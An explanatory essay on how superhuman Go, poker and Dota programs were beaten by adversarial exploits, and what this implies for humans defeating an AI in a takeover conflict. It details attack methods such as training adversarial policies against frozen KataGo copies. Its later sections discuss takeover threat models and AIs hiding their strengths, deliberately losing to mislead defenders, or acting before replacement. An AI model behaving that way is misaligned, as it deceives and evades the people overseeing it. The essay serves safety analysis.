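# What exploits against game-playing AI show about defeating an AI in open-ended conflict

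## Why are defeats of game-playing AI cited in arguments about AI takeover?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Open-source developers have since built stronger programs, and the best of these, KataGo, routinely beats top professionals. But in early 2023, Kellin Pelrine won fourteen of fifteen games against a top Go program. Gary Marcus stressed in his newsletter post on the match, *David beats Go-liath*, that Pelrine was a strong amateur, not a champion or a professional.

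Pelrine had no computer help during play, but he had studied one trick beforehand. The trick was to let the program surround a small group of his stones, then surround the stones encircling them. A weak human player would see the danger in time. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent until a move or two before it loses the stones, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety.

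The result interests people who don't play Go because of what it might imply about AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and humans cannot get it back. A lot of writing on takeover assumes that an AI far more intelligent than people would win a conflict with them. Pelrine's games look like a counterexample because the weaker player won repeatedly by knowing one weakness of the stronger player.

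### Superhuman on average

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "stronger", which can refer to average-case or worst-case strength. David Wu, the computer scientist who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American in July 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Average-case strength is how well a program does against the opponents and positions it usually meets, while worst-case strength is how well it does against whatever opponent or position suits it least. Ratings and exhibition matches measure almost only average-case strength.

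A program can have a high rating and still fail badly in rare positions. In the comments under the LessWrong explainer, Wu guessed that fewer than one game in a thousand naturally produces a large, seriously endangered ring of stones of the kind Pelrine aimed for. A program could misjudge every one of them and its rating would barely move. Adam Gleave, who led much of the research on these attacks, has started saying "typically superhuman" instead of "superhuman." *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a July 2023 summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, makes the same point that one system can outplay top professionals in the common case and do worse than an amateur in certain situations. In Go, this gap persisted at a level well above the best humans, although some people had assumed it would close by itself once systems became capable enough.

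### How to measure a weakness

An exploit is a way of acting that beats a particular opponent through a specific weakness, without being stronger in general. Game theory has a way to put a number on the weakness. Start by fixing the opponent's strategy, meaning a complete rule for what it does in every situation, including the odds with which it randomizes. Of all the possible replies to that strategy, the one with the highest average payoff is the best response. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is also the value of the game, which is the average payoff a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is how much more than that value the best response can win:

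$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

Here σ is the fixed strategy, τ runs over all possible replies, u(τ, σ) is the average payoff to the player who uses τ, and v is the value of the game to that player. If a strategy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can average more than v against it.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of the game is 0, because either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing each option a third of the time. Now take an opponent who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each:

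| Reply | Wins | Draws | Loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, so the opponent's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. The paper player has a more than 99% chance of finishing ahead over a hundred rounds but only a 50% chance of winning any single round, so exploiting a real weakness can still be unreliable when there is only one round.

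The paper player is also terrible, because anyone who notices the pattern and switches to scissors wins every round. This is possible because rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning that paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper, so the players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

Go has a loop like this near the top level of play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a program built only to beat one particular AI system, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, then beat the adversarial policy convincingly, as the team's web page *Human games* records. KataGo, which beats professionals, would easily beat a novice who didn't know how to exploit it.

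The size of the Go exploit matters as much as its existence. If the players swap colors between games, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry, so a 97 percent win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at no less than 0.94 out of a possible 1. This edge is far larger than the slim one in rock-paper-scissors, and someone who had it would be happy to play just one game.

### The hopeful argument

Readers who take comfort from the Go results seem to be reasoning roughly as follows.

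1. Very capable AI systems will keep serious weaknesses.
2. Humans can find those weaknesses.
3. Humans can use them in a conflict with the AI.
4. So superior intelligence does not guarantee the AI victory.

The conclusion is weak as it stands, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human success would make it true, and that is too low to be reassuring. A reassuring argument would have to show that humans have a good chance of success, or at least enough of a chance to deter an AI. That requires each premise to hold in a fairly strong form.

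The claim that weaknesses will persist has the best support. FAR.AI, the non-profit research organization that Gleave runs, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, and that none doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, 45 percent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 percent that they never would, which implies an 80 percent chance that the first transformative systems will be vulnerable. These are subjective guesses from March 2023, but later work in Go hasn't undermined them. FAR.AI trained a superhuman Go program that used a quite different type of neural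 network, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the adversarial policy, after some further training, beat it too.

FAR.AI itself raised a reasonable argument on the other side. Codebreakers beat codemakers for most of history, but codemakers later gained the advantage. The encryption standard that the United States adopted in 2001 is still, as far as anyone knows, secure in practice. AI systems could also become secure, particularly if they end up doing the research that fixes their own vulnerabilities.

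The premise that humans can find the weaknesses needs qualifying, because a computer search found this one and humans learned it afterwards. Commenters on the LessWrong explainer argued about whether that counts. One of them imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to train a program against him, then winning with what the program found. The post's author thought you would really have beaten Carlsen, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever the knowledge came from. That answer seems right for a conflict with an AI, since nobody would care about the credit. But the example also shows that the premise has to assume humans have computing power and something very close to a copy of the opponent.

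The Go results provide almost no direct evidence about exploiting a weakness in a real conflict, because Pelrine played a game that both sides had, in effect, agreed to play.

### Who has drawn the conclusion

Few people have defended the hopeful argument at length. The clearest statement of it is a passing remark in the comments on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, another LessWrong post on Pelrine's match ("SOTA" means state of the art). The commenter expected the first superintelligent system that humans put to serious use to have several weaknesses of this kind, and thought they could serve as a third line of defense for keeping the system correctable. This is a modest claim, since a third line of defense is needed only when the first two have failed.

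The post's author reached a similar conclusion less directly, treating a weakness like KataGo's as inconclusive evidence that deep learning (the method behind nearly all current AI) lacks something that human intelligence has. If so, the systems would be generally weaker than they look, and the more dramatic takeover scenarios would be less likely. This is a reason to doubt that the AI would be superior in the first place, whereas the numbered argument is that superiority, even if granted, would not settle the outcome. Marcus's view is closer to that of the post's author. He concluded from the match that deep learning may fail to extend to novel circumstances, and he quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that people had been "far too hasty" in ascribing superhuman intelligence to machines. Neither Marcus nor Russell mentioned takeover in these comments.

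One participant in the same thread described what they called the usual response, that taking over the world doesn't require much robustness. On this view, an AI would need only some resistance to attackers who cannot see its internals, and none to attackers who can. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for this, and it's hard to know what the evidence would be, but the hopeful argument does overlook that an AI could have a weakness without losing because of it.

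Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, resisted the conclusion more explicitly. He told Scientific American that the results might "superficially suggest" that humans will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time. For him, the main lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today". FAR.AI found the results worrying because many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helper systems that train or check the main one. If all such AI systems are exploitable, the helpers are too, and the AI they are supposed to check may be best placed to exploit them.

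### The objection, in five parts

People who reject the comparison with Go tend to say that a real conflict is not a game. This objection combines at least five independent claims, which do not all count against the same premise.

- There would be no rehearsal. This counts against the premise that humans can find the weaknesses. Rehearsal means finding, testing and practicing an exploit before the contest in which it has to work. One LessWrong commenter called it "heavily load bearing" that the adversarial policy could train against a faithful copy of the Go program for as long as it needed. Another compared this to playing a human professional, traveling back in time and playing again, millions of times over. FAR.AI used the same reasoning with the roles reversed: an AI that wanted to fool a one-off safety check would find it difficult, partly because it could not practice on the check by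 trial and error.

- There would be only one attempt. This counts against the premise that humans can use a weakness in a conflict. Pelrine could afford to lose a game, as he did, and play the next one. A commenter also pointed out that human experts who lose to a trick remember it, or hear about it, while a Go program goes on losing until someone retrains it. A hostile AI might resemble the human experts in this. How much the claim matters depends on rehearsal, since an exploit that has already won 97 practice games in 100 hardly needs a second try.

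- There would be no fixed rules. This also counts against use. A Go program can place a stone or pass, and nothing else. An exploit that relies on such limits may fail when the limits go. The first exploit against KataGo shows how fragile the dependence can be. It induced the program to pass too early, and it won because the computer scoring rules count stones that human players would remove as dead. Under the rules humans use, KataGo wins those same games, as commenters on the LessWrong thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* were quick to say. (One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the rules in question, so the mistake was a real one. The later exploit that Pelrine used doesn't depend on scoring at all.) The absence of rules helps the hopeful argument elsewhere, though. Programmers can write a tic-tac-toe player with zero exploitability, and FAR.AI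 expected even a limit on exploitability to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings, which makes it more likely that weaknesses persist.

- The AI could avoid unfamiliar ground. Here again the target is the premise about use. KataGo has to answer whatever position is on the board. An AI in an open-ended conflict could put off the fight, or keep it to areas where its abilities are well tested. How free it would be to wait is disputed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up the view that a misaligned AI would never gamble on a long shot, and answers that it might have to. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model whose developers will replace it within months may need to act as soon as it has any chance at all.

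- There would be no clear win condition. In Go the capture of one large group can decide the game, and then the game is over. Tricking an AI into one bad mistake during a conflict might cost it a data center or a week, after which it carries on, so the claim counts against use. It also counts, less obviously, against finding the weakness in the first place. The adversarial policy learned from games that each ended in a win or a loss. Without an agreed result to train on, a search for exploits has to use some substitute measure of success, and an exploit that scores well on the substitute may do little damage in the conflict itself.

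## How were superhuman Go and poker programs beaten?

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and the program uses both to search through possible continuations before it plays. The number of positions it examines before each move, called its number of visits, is a rough measure of how much computation it uses. KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

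Wang and colleagues trained their adversarial policy against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn or change while they probed it. They limited themselves to gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, the internal numbers that hold what the network has learned. During a game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

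### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary's training procedure mostly followed KataGo's, but the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to change. A program that plays itself can predict its opponent's replies by working out what it would do in the same position, but this would predict KataGo's moves poorly. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search therefore looked up the likely move in KataGo's network, which requires gray-box access. The lookup left out KataGo's own search, so the predictions were slightly inaccurate. The researchers also built an exact version that simulated the whole search, but this multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits. It did not improve their strongest attack in the range they had enough compute to test.

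The adversary started from random play, partly because a beginner is more likely to stumble on strange weaknesses than a program that already plays well. But a random player loses practically every game to KataGo, and it's hard to learn only from losses. KataGo's design helped because its networks also learn to predict things such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, and they can learn this even from a lost game.

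The researchers also trained the adversary against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers have released versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weaker version and move to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the longer of the two training runs, once the adversary could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's visits, up to 131,072.

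### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 data-center chip, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

One exploit made KataGo pass too early. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left some doomed stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the computer scoring system KataGo had trained with, doomed stones stay on the board, so KataGo got no points for territory that still had the adversary's stones in it. The adversary's corner had no KataGo stones in it, so it counted in full.

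Search weakened the trick. When KataGo had just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, or to 88 percent if the adversary used the computationally intensive exact simulation. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, and the patch hardly affected KataGo's strength in ordinary play.

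On its own, this attack would have been easy to dismiss, because it exploited a quirk at the end of the game and a simple, common-sense change fixed it.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers ran the whole process again on the patched KataGo. This time training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of KataGo's own training compute, and the adversary learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, the trick that Pelrine later used. The trick also worked on KataGo without the patch:

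| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows come from 50 games each, so the true figure at ten million visits could easily be 60 or 80 percent. Longer search clearly helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical defense because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. An earlier superhuman program used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals.

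The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, which suggests that it wasn't winning by looking further ahead. Playing oddly was not enough either. The researchers wrote several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the patched KataGo.

### KataGo's confidence

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the adversary captured its ring of stones. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

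The team's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game from a later round of attacks, in which KataGo used 65,536 visits. KataGo had loosely closed its ring by about move 98. Its last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured the ring on move 217. KataGo therefore had more than a hundred moves to detect the danger.

Researchers only partly understand why the estimate is so wrong. David Wu suggested that the network had learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that works on ordinary groups but fails on large rings. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, with a complete ring in only one of each pair. The network's internal activity was fairly similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training against the attack changed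 the network in the same places. These findings give some idea of where in the network the error occurs, but they don't explain how it developed.

### A person repeats the attack

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records. Playing on an online Go server without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed before the game begins. A human professional with that head start would be virtually certain to beat anybody. Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

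The human results show that the adversary had found an idea that a person could understand and adapt during a game, not just a sequence of moves that only works when repeated exactly. The idea also works, with varying success, on other Go programs. Yet thousands of enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited either weakness.

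### Three defenses

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developers changed its training in December 2022 so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. Its win rate rose back to 47 percent at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000 visits (in only 40 games). It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

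Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and added two of their own. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced the type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defense, which is the right test because a real attacker would adapt, and none of the three defenses withstood them.

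| Defense | Fresh attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
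| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New adversary from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was the only one of these that didn't involve a ring. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly offers it two stones, and captures them. Superko then forbids KataGo from capturing one stone back, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have been dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift.

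Training the gift adversary took 6 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network matches the best humans at around 64 visits, so at 512 visits it is well above them. The attack becomes less effective when KataGo searches much more than that. Pelrine carried out the attack against KataGo at a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right positions, but KataGo never made the gift.

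He had more success with the new cyclic attacks. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he failed more than twenty times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The last step was hard, and several times KataGo detected the threat and escaped after he had surrounded the ring. He finally won by using a distraction. He threatened to cut off the tail of the ring, which looked like an ordinary attempt to win some stones but also brought the whole ring closer to capture. With the bigger-ring version of the attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try. The defense had therefore made exploitation harder for humans but had not prevented it.

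The most ambitious defense ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and it soon beat that adversary more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. Then the adversary trained against the new KataGo and usually found another way to win. All the adversaries attacked rings. The variations were slight to a human, who could avoid one about as easily as another, but KataGo had to learn to avoid each almost separately.

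The defense gave KataGo some protection at higher visit counts. The adversary from outside the series, which had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. But it won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, where the original cyclic adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. Only the last adversary of the series, trained with 26 percent of the defender's compute, did well at very high visit counts.

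An attacker used far less compute than it took to train the defended program, but within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might secure it. Nobody had such a collection, because attacks took a lot of compute to find and the searches kept producing ones that used rings.

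The third defense replaced the convolutional network used in nearly all strong Go programs. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small patches, which fits Wu's explanation that KataGo judges safety locally. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program reached about top-human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost most of its games to the retrained cyclic adversary, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause of the weakness. The researchers suspected self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never have to deal with a ring.

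### Does it still work?

The newest KataGo network in those experiments dates from May 2024, so they can't settle whether the programs of 2026 have the same weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, said that people could lure AI into mistakes in the AlphaGo era but now had to meet it with skill (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*). Another of the world's best-known players has made remarks that point the other way. Shin then won his match against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap (羅, 2026, *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*).

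Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, claimed in an August 2026 livestream that humans can now beat the highest-level Go AI by pretending to be stupid. He said that the player makes messy moves, the AI follows along, and its position slowly dies, and that this works even when the AI gets nine free stones. The claim appears in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded report on the Chinese news site. The report doesn't include a game record, the name and version of the program that lost, or how long the program had to think.

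Ke credited people who had used a very weak AI to beat strong ones, and said that humans then found they could do the same. His account sounds a lot like the work from 2022 and 2023, including the nine stones. He may have been describing that work to a new audience, so his claim is weak evidence about current programs.

### Poker and the unbeatable strategy

Wang and colleagues suggested that Go programmers might borrow from poker, where programs have trained by counterfactual regret minimization. Roughly, the program plays against itself many times, tracks how much better each alternative choice would have done, and shifts toward the choices that would have done better. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy moves toward an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability,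 which means a player can announce it in advance and still not lose on average.

A poker player can bluff at a rate that an opponent can't exploit, even if the opponent knows the rate. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player who holds either the best hand or nothing bets another $100. The opponent can fold, which gains nothing, or call, which wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 against the best hand. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. If half the bets were bluffs, calling would make $50 on average, so the opponent could exploit the bluffing.

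The guarantee covers only averages, and it doesn't hold with three or more players. It also requires a strategy that is at or near equilibrium. Michael Bowling and colleagues got very close for one kind of poker, two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). Against a perfect counterstrategy, their strategy would lose an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per hand. That is so little that someone could play the counterstrategy for a lifetime and still be unable to show that they weren't just lucky.

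No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, is far too large for this. Programmers used to solve a simplified game instead, with a handful of bet sizes and with similar hands lumped together, and apply the solution to the real one. They knew the result was approximate, but the error was hard to measure.

In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling presented a way to test how exploitable a poker program is that takes little computation. Their method, local best response, needs to know how the program would act with every possible hand. After each of the program's actions, it updates the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then compares its own options, including a few bet sizes, on the crude assumption that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. A perfect opponent would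 plan much better, so the amount the method wins is a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

With its most effective settings, the method beat leading no-limit programs by more than three big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets, so these programs would have lost less by always folding, even though they had done well in competitions. As in Go, success against ordinary opponents had shown very little about the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that the method depends on shortcuts specific to poker, so they couldn't use it on KataGo.

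### Libratus repairs itself overnight

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals over twenty days in January 2017. The professionals compared notes and looked for weaknesses. Unusual bet sizes were a natural thing to try, because a program that has worked out replies only to certain sizes must treat any other bet as one of those sizes.

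Brown and Sandholm described the countermeasure in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Each night Libratus picked bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any it had already analyzed. It computed proper replies to them and added those to its strategy. It used the professionals' bets only to find where its own strategy most needed work. It didn't try to model the professionals or exploit their habits, which could have created new weaknesses in its strategy.

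Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. The professionals had no copy of it to practice against, and any weakness they found one day might be gone the next.

They also had to contend with luck. The number of hands needed to confirm an edge is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{e}\right)^2$$

where e is the average edge per hand and σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of the swings from one hand to the next. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the edge at the usual 5 percent significance level. Brown and Sandholm reported their result as significant at the 99.98 percent level, which puts the margin at about 3.6 times its standard error. Working backward from 120,000 hands gives a σ of about 14 big blinds.

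Professionals consider an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand substantial, but confirming one that small would take about 615,000 hands. At the Libratus match's pace of about 1,500 hands a day per professional, one person would need more than 400 days. An edge of three big blinds per hand, the size that local best response found against the older programs, would show up in about 170 hands if results varied as much from hand to hand.

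The nightly repairs made this much worse for the professionals. Together, the four of them played about 6,000 hands a day, enough to confirm an edge of roughly half a big blind per hand but nothing smaller. A weakness that took months to confirm was useless to them because the program changed every night. They could still learn a good deal by thinking through individual hands, so the limit applied only to what they could learn from the score.

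### OpenAI Five against the public

Go and poker are turn-based, but OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it online for four days, with a restricted choice of characters. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

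Twenty-nine teams beat the program, and 13 of its 42 defeats were repeat wins by those teams. That is too many to be luck, because with only the average 0.6 percent chance of winning each game, the 29 teams would have needed more than 2,000 further games between them to win 13 more. Some teams had either found a repeatable way to win or were just much better than the rest, and the totals don't show which. The public had no copy of the program to train against, and 99 percent of the teams that played never won.

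### The conditions the attackers enjoyed

The KataGo adversary and the local best response method had nearly every advantage an attacker could want. The professionals who lost to Libratus had the fewest. Libratus was probably also closer to an equilibrium than the programs Lisý and Bowling tested, which may partly explain the loss. All four sets of attackers played under fixed rules against an opponent that could not decline to play.

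| Condition | Adversary against KataGo | Local best response against poker programs | Professionals against Libratus | Public against OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen opponent | Yes | Yes | No, it changed overnight | Yes |
| Own copy to probe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unlimited free losses | Yes | Yes | No, 120,000 hands with prize money at stake | Free, but only for four days |
| Immediate result | Yes | Yes | Yes, but any one hand was mostly luck | Yes |
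| Same rules each time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent had to play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

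## Could defenders find and rehearse an exploit before a conflict?

The researchers who beat KataGo had a copy of it that never changed, and they could lose to it as often as they liked. People preparing for a conflict with an AI might have neither advantage. The AI would probably be more capable than any they had tested, and it might behave differently once it could win. No one could safely practice by letting it try to win.

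### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the AI safety institute he founded. He was writing about alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, rather than beating an AI in a fight. His central claim is that humans have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again. Yudkowsky didn't claim that alignment was impossible, and he thought that people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good.

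Much the same argument applies to exploits. Someone who loses to KataGo can start another game, but a practice fight against an AI that could take over would carry the same risks as a real one. Defenders would have to practice on a weaker system and hope that the same exploit worked on the stronger one.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect weaker systems to be a misleading guide to stronger ones. Some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence, or may return after a patch seemed to fix them. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway among all the problems, about half of them would first appear after AIs had started deceiving people. He also expected capabilities to jump, causing many problems to appear at about the same time.

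Developers could try to get around this by tricking an AI into thinking it could win and watching what it did. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this proposal in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really win, and that it sees a fake weapon instead of a real one. Being told that you have a way to escape is also different from building one yourself and understanding it in detail. A safety method that works on the fooled AI has therefore only been tested before AIs can win, and it has to work afterwards.

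An AI could deceive defenders during rehearsal by hiding its strengths, so they might prepare for an opponent much weaker than the real one. It could also lose on purpose and leave them with an exploit that doesn't work. But it couldn't hide a weakness it hadn't detected. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones showed up in every test because nothing in KataGo detected it.

### What weaker systems can teach

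Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there would be a first critical try, but argued that people could learn from experiments and failures before it. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing having a first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. For example, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures on which they could test their methods.

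Christiano also doubted there would be a sudden jump. Developers keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so no method has to carry over from very weak systems to very strong ones in one step. Training rewards impressive results, so an AI that concealed its abilities would score badly. People should therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can design molecular machines.

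This suggests that defenders could study a system closely related to the dangerous one, which would help them rehearse. But studying it might not show them how it would act in a conflict, since training rewards an AI for doing its tasks and not for revealing what it would do with a chance to take over.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, made a similar point in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He wrote that AI would pass through many intermediate stages. In hacking, it might match a top expert, then a top team, and only later a leading state. He expected failures to become more serious along the way, starting with leaks of private data, so people would see many before any that could kill everyone. If humanity failed, he wrote, it would be because it "had many shots and missed them all".

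In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argued that the claim of a single attempt depends on a sharp break between current systems and superintelligence, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. She reasoned that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people get more than one chance. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

One reply to Barak's post defined the gap, without mentioning speed, as the one between situations where people can observe and learn from their failures and situations where "failure kills the observer". However smoothly AI moves from the first to the second, lessons from the first still have to work in the second. Another commenter described how wide the gap might be. Suppose that AIs above some level of capability can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a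 much higher level. Researchers could then study hostile AIs only below the first level, although their methods would have to work at the second. The AIs they caught might also be unrepresentative, because those would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

The reply is right that gradual progress doesn't remove the last step. But gradual progress does make that step smaller, and a small step may be enough for an exploit. Alignment has to hold in every situation where the AI could do serious harm, whereas an exploit needs only one weakness to survive. Suppose that defenders know of ten weaknesses in an AI's predecessor, and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of surviving in the new AI. The chance that at least one survives is

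$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

This is generous to the defenders, because one change in training might remove all ten exploits at once, and defenders wouldn't know which had survived until they tried them. Still, the first-critical-try argument is weaker against exploits than against alignment, because it shows that defenders can't be sure their preparation will work, and the hopeful argument doesn't depend on certainty.

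Christiano was optimistic about learning, but not about winning a fight. In the same post he wrote that if very powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control. He also thought an AI catastrophe could easily look like an abrupt coup that humans had little opportunity to resist. He wanted people to use experiments to avoid the conflict, whereas the hopeful argument uses them to prepare for it.

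### What a developer would have

An AI's developer can use the system's weights to search for exploits, which Wang and colleagues did not do when they trained their adversary against the Go program KataGo. With the weights, the developer can calculate which small changes to an input would push the system most strongly toward a mistake, and this is usually much faster than trial and error. The developer can also examine the network's internal activity during a successful attack, which might show whether a later version still makes the same error.

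Training records could be just as useful. KataGo misjudged rings at least partly because they seldom came up when it played itself. A developer who knows what a system trained on can start the search for weaknesses with situations that were rare or missing.

Earlier versions of the AI are less of an extra advantage than they might seem, because the Go researchers had them too. Wang and colleagues trained against them and also used them to test how well an attack on one version worked on another.

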